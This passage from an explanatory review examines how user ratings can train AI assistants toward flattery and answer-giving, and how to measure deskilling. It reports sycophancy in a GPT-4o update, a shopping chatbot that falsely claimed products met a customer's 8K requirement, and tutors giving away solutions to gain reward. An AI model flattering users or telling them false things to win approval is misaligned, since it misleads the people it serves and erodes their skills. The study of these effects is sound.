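Users' opinions also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

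OpenAI's explanation, which it called an early assessment, is useful first-hand evidence that ratings can make an assistant worse, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not report how the model would have behaved without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

OpenAI did not measure anyone's skill, and a loss of skill would have been harder to catch than sycophancy. The flattery was visible in the answers, and the company recognised the problem within two days of completing the release. But an update that made students slightly worse at algebra could have produced answers that looked excellent, and none of the pre-release checks OpenAI listed would have shown what the students could do alone.

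### Do users give good ratings to conversations that may harm them?

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one pattern, users repeatedly had Claude write their messages to a romantic interest. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

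The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgments or actions.

The ratings looked different when the harm seemed to have already happened. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted or made judgments against their own values, because these conversations often contained signs of regret. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The ratings therefore reflected only the harms that users had noticed. Gradual skill loss would probably go unnoticed, because users rate a conversation long before they could feel the effect of a year's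 lost practice.

That is only an analogy, because Sharma and colleagues did not measure skill. They distinguish deskilling from disempowerment, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without being disempowered. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and the researchers couldn't know how the same users would have rated a different reply. The pattern held across topics, but users may have been responding to something else, such as a warm tone.

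A bias in raw ratings doesn't necessarily carry through the rest of training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best reply from larger and larger sets. If the model had favoured disempowering replies, as users appeared to, their share among its picks should have risen, but it barely changed. Selecting replies with the preference model therefore didn't make the problem much worse, but it didn't reduce it much either.

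### What people say they want and what they reward

A company could try to avoid the problem by asking users what they value. Researchers distinguish these stated preferences from revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the two in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants said how much seven qualities of an AI's responses mattered to them, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a 100-point scale.

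People said that helpfulness and being factual and informative mattered most to them. But their ratings were most strongly associated with length, which was not mentioned in the survey. Among answers to the same prompt, each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. On the same scale, relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, and refusals or disclaimers about being an AI with 2.1 fewer.

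These people may still have been right about their own priorities. They perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone who cares about facts could reward length without meaning to. People who valued a quality tended to give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong in it, but on average they did not favour answers that scored higher on a simple text measure of that quality, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality.

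Something similar could happen with learning. A user who wants to learn might favour answers that look instructive, with long explanations and neat headings, whether or not she could do the task afterwards. The dataset can't show this, because learning was not among the seven qualities and nobody was tested on what they had learned.

Specific requests predicted people's ratings of length better than their general priorities did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. Likewise, a request such as "give me a hint first" may be a better guide for a developer than a profile that lists learning among the user's values.

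It would be hard to tell from ratings alone which users want teaching. Chen and colleagues correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher 65.8% of the time without any information about the participant. Participants had a median of six conversations each, and adding the most useful personal information improved accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

### Do students like the tutors that teach them?

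Many students seem to use AI mainly to get answers. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 conversations from university courses, 400 with tools designed to teach and 100 with an unrestricted assistant. Students were mainly seeking answers in 66.5% of the conversations with the teaching tools and 92% of those with the unrestricted assistant.

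Kobler and colleagues describe a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion", in which the features that make students like an AI tutor may also reduce how much they learn from it. Their evidence supports a weaker claim. They report no satisfaction ratings for the 500 conversations, so the test comes from 100 conversations in another dataset, where satisfaction was unrelated to whether students were exploring ideas or looking for answers (a correlation of −0.02). An inversion would require a negative correlation. They also classified what students asked for but did not test what they learned. A student who uses one of the teaching tools to quiz herself on past exam questions may be learning a lot without exploring anything.

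Even if satisfaction has zero correlation with whether students are trying to learn, training on it is a problem, because it gives a reward model no basis for favouring teaching.

Two tutoring experiments measured learning, and their results differ. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026), programming students used one of two AI tutors. One asked Socratic questions to help students work out answers themselves, while the other suggested better prompts that students could copy and paste. By the final session, students with the Socratic tutor performed about as well on the tasks as the other group and had learned more, but they rated their tutor less favourably. The researchers suspect that the ratings mostly reflected ease of use. As in the worked example, a company that chose between the tutors by their ratings would have kept the less effective one.

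Students don't always dislike being made to think, though. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes an online experiment in which a Socratic tutor stepped in after each mistake. People who used it reported more interest and less frustration than those who received other kinds of feedback. The researchers had expected them to find learning more burdensome because the tutor took more of their time. It helped them resolve 64% of their errors, which may be why the extra time didn't bother them.

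In the same experiment, participants rated explanations of the correct answer as more effective than the answer alone, but the explanations did not reliably improve learning.

In the Turkish maths experiment, a school that chose between the two chatbots by how useful students found their practice would have picked GPT Tutor and avoided the one that lowered exam scores. But the same ratings also made GPT Tutor look better than the textbook, and the exam results did not confirm that.

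Users who want to learn may reward teaching in their preference feedback, depending on how well they can recognise it. In the worked example, a student who counts felt learning double prefers the direct answer even more, by 0.36 instead of 0.28, because it also seems to teach her more. If she becomes a better judge, and the weight of fluency in her felt learning drops from 0.8 to 0.5, her felt learning is then 0.4 for the direct answer and 0.5 for the guided one. If she also counts felt learning triple, she will rate the guided answer higher, by 2.2 to 2.1. The chess players who wanted no tips in future seem to have been in this position.

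Some people will prefer an answer even when they can tell it is worse. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of true and false AI answers, in most cases mixed with refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. A hint is more useful than a refusal, but it also leaves the question open, and some users may rate it lower for that.

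### Rating an answer after the outcome

Immediate ratings require users to guess how useful an answer will turn out to be. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting ratings once the outcome is known, which they call hindsight feedback. They tested the idea mainly with chatbots that advise shoppers. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to tell people what they hoped to hear. In one case, it said two products had the 8K resolution a customer required, when neither did.

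Liang and colleagues trained a second chatbot on ratings given after the evaluator learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirements. During training, a language model played the customer and simulated the outcome. The researchers then had 200 people use the chatbots for simulated purchases.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
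| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

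Hindsight would be less informative about skill. A shopper can check whether her television is 8K, but a student can't tell from a later test score whether a different kind of answer would have taught her more. A company could address this by randomly assigning users to direct or guided answers, testing everyone later, and asking for ratings after they see their scores. The average ratings might then favour the guided answers. But the company would have to wait for the learning to happen, and once it had the test scores, it would have much less need for the ratings.

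Simulating the outcome would avoid the wait, but the simulation would have to predict how much a person will learn from an answer. Liang and colleagues did not attempt this, and it is much harder than looking up the resolution of a television.

### Learning modes

A company can also offer a learning mode, in which the assistant gives hints and asks questions before it offers a solution. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default can't suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. A separate mode would let users who want teaching ask for it.

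Instructions alone can change a model's teaching style a great deal. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), AI tutors taught simulated students, and another model scored how far each tutor pushed for rigorous thinking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 out of 1 with a plain prompt and 0.92 with a prompt that set out the scoring criteria. Disclosing the criteria makes this a generous test, and no human students took part.

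The evidence from people is more modest. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI tutors can improve learning, but that the benefit depends on how the tutor teaches, how engaged the learner is and how researchers measure learning. They found little evidence on whether the knowledge lasts or carries over to new problems.

Students also have to tolerate being guided instead of given the answer. Kobler and colleagues compared two AI tutors in the same biochemistry course. The first asked questions but gave the answer when a student pressed for it, while the second kept asking guiding questions until the student showed some understanding. Students' resistance to guidance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 with the first tutor and 0.33 with the second. Tiredness and exam pressure may explain part of the difference, because the second tutor came later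 in the semester and nearly 60% of its use fell in a single exam week, when students had the least time for guiding questions.

Telling students why the tutor is holding back might help. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were infrequent, but not when they were frequent. A tutor that withholds every answer would be closer to the frequent case.

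A student can switch from an optional mode back to the ordinary assistant the night before an exam. The mode could also stop serving its purpose over time if the company trains it on users' ratings, because the easiest way to please an impatient student is to give the answer sooner.

### Rewarding what the user can do alone

The most direct remedy is to reward the assistant for how well people perform later without it. Macina and colleagues tried this with a simulated student. One language model tutors a weaker one through a maths problem, and the weaker model then attempts a similar problem with all the tutor's messages hidden. If the student's success rate on the new problem is *p* before the tutoring and *q* after it, the tutor's reward for an improvement, before a discount for using too many words, is

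reward = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

A rise from 40% to 70% earns 0.5, because the student has made half of the possible improvement. In an earlier method, the student retook the same problem with the tutor's messages still visible. The tutor could do well by giving away the answer, so the method rewarded something close to assisted performance.

The stricter test did not stop tutors from giving away solutions, so Macina and colleagues also had to penalise a tutor whenever it did so or said something false. Without these penalties, their smallest tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with them. Yet the simulated student improved by almost the same amount in both cases (0.23 and 0.25). The student still had access to its own messages during the test, so it could presumably reuse a solution it had copied into them, whereas a person who copies a solution may remember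 none of it.

The reward also covered only one problem at a time, so the fully trained tutor stopped asking the student to work independently, which has benefits that build over many problems. This is a serious limitation for preventing deskilling, which may take months of use to appear.

More realistic simulated students could help. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators of 60 real learners of chess, English writing and maths from records of their work. The chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating the same player. They then used a simulator as the reward for training a chess tutor. Experts rated this tutor as more accurate and better at guiding players than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. This comparison still relied on ratings, though from experts, rather than on how well people played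 after using the tutor.

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course for high-school students in Taipei. All the students had the same AI tutor. For a randomly chosen half, an algorithm estimated each student's mastery from their code and chats with the tutor, then picked the practice problems predicted to raise it most. The others got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. On a written exam taken without devices, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, based on 770 students. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations among beginners and almost zero among students who already knew some Python.

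The algorithm chose the problems and did not change how the chatbot answered questions. It relied on estimates of mastery because the exam came only at the end. But it was optimized for skill rather than satisfaction, and an unaided test confirmed the gain. Neither this trial nor the simulations rewarded a system for preserving a skill that professionals already had. Doing so would require repeated tests over the time the skill takes to fade.

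Such tests are expensive. Chung and colleagues needed a pilot study, a bank of problems that teaching assistants had checked, in-person exams and outside graders. A company would have to test roughly 700 people on each of two versions of an assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between them. Ratings cost far less to collect, and Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had already rated.

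## Which signals should oversight rely on?

A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors are losing skill can look at their AI-assisted results, read the software's logs, test the doctors without AI, or ask them. The signals that are easiest to collect tend to be the least direct measures of skill.

| Signal | What it measures | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted output | What the person and the AI produce together | Almost nothing | A good AI hides a weak person |
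| Usage logs | What the person asked for, and when | Low, but intrusive | They miss other tools and any thinking done off-screen |
| Unaided test | What the person can do alone today | Working time and new test questions | People may not try, or may remember the questions |
| Delayed unaided test | What the person can still do later | The same, plus a wait | Some people drop out or practise in between |
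| Test with planted AI errors | Whether the person catches the AI's mistakes | Realistic errors, written in advance | It rewards blanket suspicion unless false alarms count |
| Self-report | What the person believes or wants | Very low | Beliefs about skill can be wrong |

### Assisted scores

The more of a job an AI can do by itself, the less the finished work reveals about the person. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, put this into a formula. They assume that someone who can do the human part of a task passes it, and that someone who can't do it pastes the task into the AI and sends back the reply. If the AI's reply passes with probability *c*, and the person can do her part with probability *F*, her chance of passing is

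*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*

Suppose an analyst can do her part of 80% of tasks, and the AI's unedited reply passes 90% of the time. She will pass 98% of tasks. If her skill halves to 40%, she will still pass 94%. If her company also switches to a model whose replies pass 95% of the time, she will pass 97%, and her manager will see a drop of one percentage point.

Making the tasks harder may not help. In about 700 simulated runs, Peh and colleagues found that a current commercial model could do many of the things they had hoped only a person could do, such as noticing that two figures in the materials conflicted. They are developing a commercial test of AI skills, so they have an interest in finding simpler tests inadequate, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

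An experiment with logic puzzles shows how assisted scores can mislead. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then with or without AI for 20 minutes, then alone again. During the middle round, two of three randomly assigned groups could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each press deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

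The researchers measured performance as correctly placed objects per minute, and predicted everyone's final score from their score in the middle round. People who had used the button did 0.22 objects per minute worse than predicted, and people who hadn't used it did 0.15 better. Neither number means much alone, because the researchers fitted one line to everybody and the errors had to balance out, but the gap between them is about a tenth of the average final score. A manager who saw two people with the same middle-round score would have overrated the one who had used the button.

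In another experiment, people who scored higher with a chatbot's help tended to score lower without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants finished a game of Othello, a board game, with the chatbot's help, then two similar games alone. Among the 97 who completed every game, the correlation between assisted and unassisted scores was −0.31. One player asked "where?!" and then "now?" four times, won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs, and averaged 24 alone. Another never asked for a move and finished the assisted game with 19 discs, but averaged 36 alone.

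Li and colleagues picked these players as extreme cases. The set-up also favoured copying, because the players were not experts and the researchers gave the chatbot the best next move each time. When an AI is often wrong, people need more skill to produce good work with it, so their assisted scores should be more informative about their skill.

### Clues in how people use the AI

Logs record behaviour rather than results, and it matters which behaviour a company looks at. In the puzzle experiment, once Wu and colleagues had allowed for starting ability, how much people improved was related to the share of time they spent on each puzzle before first asking for help, but not to how many times they pressed the button. An extra minute of working alone, out of the 20, was associated with final answers about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster.

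This result is tentative because it was barely distinguishable from zero, and no longer clearly distinguishable after the researchers adjusted for which group people were in. People also chose when to ask for help, so the most motivated may have both worked alone for longer and learned more. But the result fits the earlier finding that students who tried problems before consulting the AI did better on the exam.

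What people type may also be informative. Li and colleagues studied 139 people playing Connect Four, then 111 playing Othello. They looked for messages in which players wrote out their reasoning, for example by proposing a move and saying why it looked good.

| Signal | Connect Four, later score alone | Othello, later score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that reasoned aloud | 0.18 | 0.36 |
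| Score with the chatbot | No clear relationship | −0.31 |
| Self-rated skill before playing | No clear relationship | No clear relationship |
| Feeling of success after playing alone | Not reported | 0.41 |

If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 means that the Othello player who reasoned aloud more in any pair would also do better alone about 62% of the time. For Connect Four, the figure is about 56%. Reasoning aloud may therefore help decide whom to offer a test or training, but it is far too weak a signal for judging an individual. It may also just be a sign that a player was already paying attention to the board. Li and colleagues did not assign anyone to reason aloud, so they can't say whether encouraging it would help.

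Behaviour does better than self-report in the table, but the comparison isn't fair because Li and colleagues excluded anyone who described themselves as a skilled player, which left little variation in self-rated skill. Under these conditions, even an objective measure failed. Among Othello players who never had the chatbot, getting the first move right did not predict scores in the later games.

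Players' self-reports after playing alone were a slightly better signal than their reasoning aloud. They could see from the board how the game had ended, which must have helped. But these ratings were biased. People who had used the chatbot earlier rated their success alone at 2.95 out of 7, while people who had never had it gave 2.51, although both groups scored about the same. A company that compared only the ratings would credit the chatbot with an improvement that the scores don't show.

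Logs can also catch mistakes in self-reports. Roughly a hundred people had access to the button, and Wu and colleagues excluded eight of them because their answers about whether they had used it contradicted the logs, even though the session had typically taken less than an hour.

But behavioural signals will probably become less reliable once people know they are being watched. Workers rewarded for showing their reasoning can add a sentence of it to every prompt, and those rewarded for working alone first can wait a minute before asking. Workers may also reasonably object to having their conversations read.

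### Testing people without the AI

Usage logs record tasks and outputs, but as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, they don't show whether users are getting better at doing those tasks on their own. Finding that out requires observing how users perform without the AI.

Employers can measure workers' unaided skill without giving an exam. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) suggests measuring it on tasks that a company keeps from the AI, or on tasks where the AI has failed and a worker must take over. The tasks kept from the AI are better for tracking change, provided the company picks them at random. Tasks the AI fails at are probably harder than average, and they will get harder as the AI improves, so a worker could do worse on them every year without losing any skill.

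Delaying the test helps separate lasting effects from tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students did a programming task with or without AI and then took a quiz on it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the task | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Quiz 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

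The AI users were still at a disadvantage two days later, so tiredness at the end of the session can't explain it. But two days is a short time for studying deskilling. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a more demanding test in which people return months later and, without the assistant, judge new claims on topics they haven't practised. They can accept a claim, reject it or withhold judgment.

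Tests with planted errors measure whether a person can supervise the AI, which is a different skill from working without it. A doctor might be excellent at reading scans alone and still accept a wrong suggestion, or be good at rejecting wrong suggestions and still miss a tumour that the software never marked. A hospital that relies on doctors to check the software needs to test for both failures, so it should plant omissions as well as wrong suggestions.

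Peh and colleagues recommend scoring false alarms as well as the errors people catch. The usual measure is

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct statements wrongly changed)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct statements scores 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. One who catches 80% of errors but also changes 80% of correct statements scores zero, because she isn't telling them apart. A test that counted only the errors caught would rate the two reviewers equally.

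The AI should usually be off for such a test. When Peh and colleagues gave the model a draft containing errors along with the source material, it corrected every error. They also suggest asking people, with the AI off, what the work they have just submitted says. They cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had handed in, including many whose code worked perfectly.

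### Isolating the AI's effect

A low unaided score doesn't show that AI caused it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling by comparing users' performance with how they would have done had they never used the algorithm, which users can never observe.

Suppose a company wants to know how an AI assistant affects its 200 programmers' debugging skills. It tests everyone without AI, then randomly assigns them to get the assistant now or in six months. Just before the second group gets access, it tests everyone again without AI. Say both groups average 60 at the start, and after six months the AI users average 66 and the others 72. The AI users have improved, but by 6 points less than they would have without the assistant. If they had instead fallen to 55 while the others stayed at 60, that would be deskilling. The company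 needs the first test to tell these cases apart.

Without a comparison group, the company would see only a rise from 60 to 66 and conclude that all was well. But practice can produce very large gains. In the puzzle experiment, the 75 people who never asked for AI help went from 2.03 correctly placed objects per minute to 3.86, an improvement of 90% in about half an hour. The group with the cheapest help gained 1.32 objects per minute, less than the 1.95 gained by the group without AI. This comparison is only suggestive, because a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

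Companies often introduce software one team at a time, so they could randomize the order at little extra cost. Teams still waiting would serve as a comparison for those that have started. Letting the most eager teams go first would spoil the comparison, since they may also be the quickest to learn. The comparison ends when the last team gets access, so a six-month rollout can't show what happens after three years.

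If everyone already uses AI, it is too late to test their skills before adoption. A company could still ask a randomly chosen group to do some of their work without AI for a few months, then see whether their scores on unaided tests rise compared with everyone else's. This would show whether practice improves the skill now, but not how much of it had been lost to AI use.

The tests also have to be comparable. People may remember the questions if a company reuses them, and new questions may be harder or easier. The company can write two versions and have half of each group take version A and then version B, and the other half take them in the opposite order. Any difference in difficulty then affects both groups equally. When doctors are assessed on their work with real patients, the groups of patients have to be comparable, which was in doubt in the Polish colonoscopy study.

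When researchers can't randomise, they can analyse very large datasets instead. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It relied on existing differences in how susceptible maths problems were to AI and how closely students were supervised, and concluded that AI had reduced both study time and learning. This evidence is weaker than a randomised study's because something else may have changed at the same time for the same problems or students.

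### Effort, practice and burden

As in the fraction experiments, people who have just lost access to an AI may do badly because they don't feel like trying. In the first of those experiments, with 354 people, Liu and colleagues found that practicing with AI reduced persistence as well as performance.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by paying for correct answers, testing on another day, and counting skipped problems separately from wrong ones. Wu and colleagues paid slightly more per puzzle in the final round than before. In that round, the group with the cheapest help was as accurate as the group without AI but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92. A test that counted only right answers would have missed this difference. It's still unclear whether the slower group was less skilled or just in less of a hurry.

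Whether a doctor has lost skill or motivation may make no difference to patients, but it affects what to do next, since training won't help much if the problem is motivation.

Some people refuse to work without AI. In METR's second trial, one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, but this would deter even more of the people who dislike working without it. Staggered access is less demanding because everyone eventually gets the AI, and those who have it go without only during the tests.

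Testing too often creates another problem: every unaided test is also practice, so quarterly tests might preserve the skill whose decline a company is trying to measure. A comparison group that takes the same tests shows whether AI users do worse under those conditions, but both groups may do better than they would have without any tests. A company that mainly wants to preserve skill might welcome that effect.

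Tests also take up people's time. To detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, a company would need about 1,400 people, as in the earlier comparison of two versions of an assistant. A one-hour test would therefore take 1,400 working hours. And if managers use the scores to decide who gets promoted or fired, workers have good reason to cram beforehand or avoid the test. Using the scores this way would also often be unfair, because short tests provide little information about individuals. In the puzzle experiment, the estimates of how much each person had improved were very uncertain, even though the average improvement was clear. Companies can avoid much of this by reporting only group averages.

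In medicine, keeping the AI off for randomly chosen patients could mean missing growths that it would have found. The number missed depends on how much the software helps. The 20 trials mentioned earlier found a benefit overall, but Margondai and colleagues cite a randomised trial that found none. Hospitals can avoid this risk by testing doctors on recorded cases.

### Combining cheap reports with a few tests

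A company doesn't have to choose between asking everyone and testing everyone. It can ask everyone how much their skill has changed, test a random subset before and after, and use the tests to correct the reports. The estimate is

average measured change in the tested group + *w* × (average reported change in everyone else − average reported change in the tested group)

where *w* is the weight given to the reports. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and tests 100 of them. Their scores fall by 4 points on average, but they report having improved by 3. The other 900 report having improved by only 2. If each extra point of reported change goes with half a point of measured change, the weight is about 0.5, and the estimate is −4 + 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −4.5. By chance, the tested employees were a little more positive than their colleagues, so they had probably declined slightly less.

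The reports in this example are far too optimistic, but this does no harm because only their relative accuracy matters. If everyone added another 10 points to their answer, the difference between the two groups would stay the same.

Statisticians now call this method prediction-powered inference, because they mostly use it with predictions from AI models in place of people's reports. But the idea is older, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that it closely matches an estimator long used in survey research. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how many tests it saves. With *n* people tested, *N* others who only give reports, and a correlation of *r* between measured and reported change, the best weight gives

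variance of the estimate = (variance of measured change / *n*) × (1 − *r*² × *N* / (*n* + *N*))

With very many reports, *N* / (*n* + *N*) is close to 1, and the variance shrinks to 1 − *r*² times its original value. The company then needs fewer tests for the same precision.

| Correlation between reported and measured change | Tests needed to match 100 tests without reports | Fewest tests at which reports help |
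|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 | 103 |
| 0.3 | 91 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 5 |

The last column uses a formula from *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The company has to estimate how much weight to give the reports from the same few tests, and a bad estimate can make the result worse than ignoring the reports. For data that follow a bell curve, reports help only if the correlation is above 1 / √(*n* − 2). With a correlation of 0.1, a company that tests 100 people would do slightly better to ignore the reports.

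With 1,000 employees, the number of reports also limits the saving. At a correlation of 0.7, testing 100 employees reduces the variance by 44%, instead of the 49% possible with unlimited reports. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) uses a slightly different approximation that gives the same figure.

For deskilling, self-reports will probably save few tests. The correlation of 0.29 between self-rated and measured ability is for people's current level. When the students in Bowman's research reported change, the correlations were near zero. The two imperfect tests in the earlier example would allow a correlation of at most about 0.7. At 0.3, the company saves nine tests in every hundred, which may not be worth the trouble unless it was running the survey anyway. It could also replace the reports with other easily collected signals, such as how long people work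 before asking for help, if these turn out to track measured change better.

The method fails if the tested people are not a random sample. If the company invites volunteers and those who fear their skills have declined stay away, the tests will miss the worst losses, and the reports can't reliably make up for that. The company should also collect everyone's reports before announcing who will take the test, because people who expect a test may answer more modestly.

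Mani and colleagues also warn that with small samples, the simplest version of the method makes the result look more certain than it is, because it uses the same tests to choose the weight and to calculate the result. In one of their simulations with 20 measured cases, the confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Splitting the tested group in half and using each half to choose the other's weight fixes this, but it takes more tests before the reports help.

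To separate the effect of AI from this average change, the company can estimate the change separately for people with and without AI and subtract one estimate from the other. It would use each group's tests to correct that group's reports. This would account for a bias like the one among the Othello players, where people who had used the chatbot felt more successful than people who hadn't.

### Does the loss matter?

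A test can show that an accountant has become worse at mental arithmetic, but not whether she minds. She may be glad to have stopped doing it, or she may have been proud of the skill and feel that she has lost something. Her self-report is the best evidence on this question, and no test score would be a reason to reject it.

Users who think their skills are intact have no reason to say whether they would miss them, so a company could first show them their results ("last year you solved eight of these ten problems alone, and this year six"). It could then ask whether they want that ability back and how much time they would spend on it. These questions are harder for people who never learned the skill, because they may not know what it would have been worth to them.

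Employers and workers may also want different things. If an assistant makes a team faster, the employer gains immediately, while a worker who later moves to a company without the assistant has to work without the skills she has lost. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) records a discussion about lost skill in which a hospital administrator said, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Another participant asked, "But what happens when the AI fails and we've forgotten how to think?"

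Other people can have a claim to a user's skill. A pilot may be happy to let her manual flying fade, but her passengers depend on it if the automation fails. A patient likewise depends on a doctor's skill if the software goes down during an operation. The claim is stronger when the person has to take over more often, when a mistake would do more harm, and when nobody else could step in. Other people have little right to insist that users of an app for writing birthday messages be able to write their own if it fails.

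In safety-critical work, regulators and employers can therefore require people to keep a skill they would rather give up. They should still consult the workers, who know how burdensome the practice is and may know which parts of the job a person has to take over. The table matches common decisions to the signals that suit them.

| Decision | Signal to rely on | What to ask users |
|---|---|---|
| Is the finished work good enough to use? | Assisted output | Which parts they are unsure about |
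| Who should get an offer of training or a test? | Logs of whether people try before asking for help | How they handled their last few tasks |
| Is AI lowering skill across the workforce? | Unaided tests before and after, with a randomly chosen comparison group | How much they think they have changed, if their answers track the tests |
| Which version of an assistant teaches more? | Delayed unaided tests of people randomly assigned to each version | Whether they would keep using it |
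| Can this person take over if the AI fails? | Her own unaided test, long enough to be reliable | How confident she is in each answer |
| Can this person catch the AI's mistakes? | Planted errors, counting false alarms | Why she accepted or changed each statement |
| Is a fading skill worth keeping? | What users want, plus the needs of anyone who depends on them | Whether they would miss it, after seeing their results |
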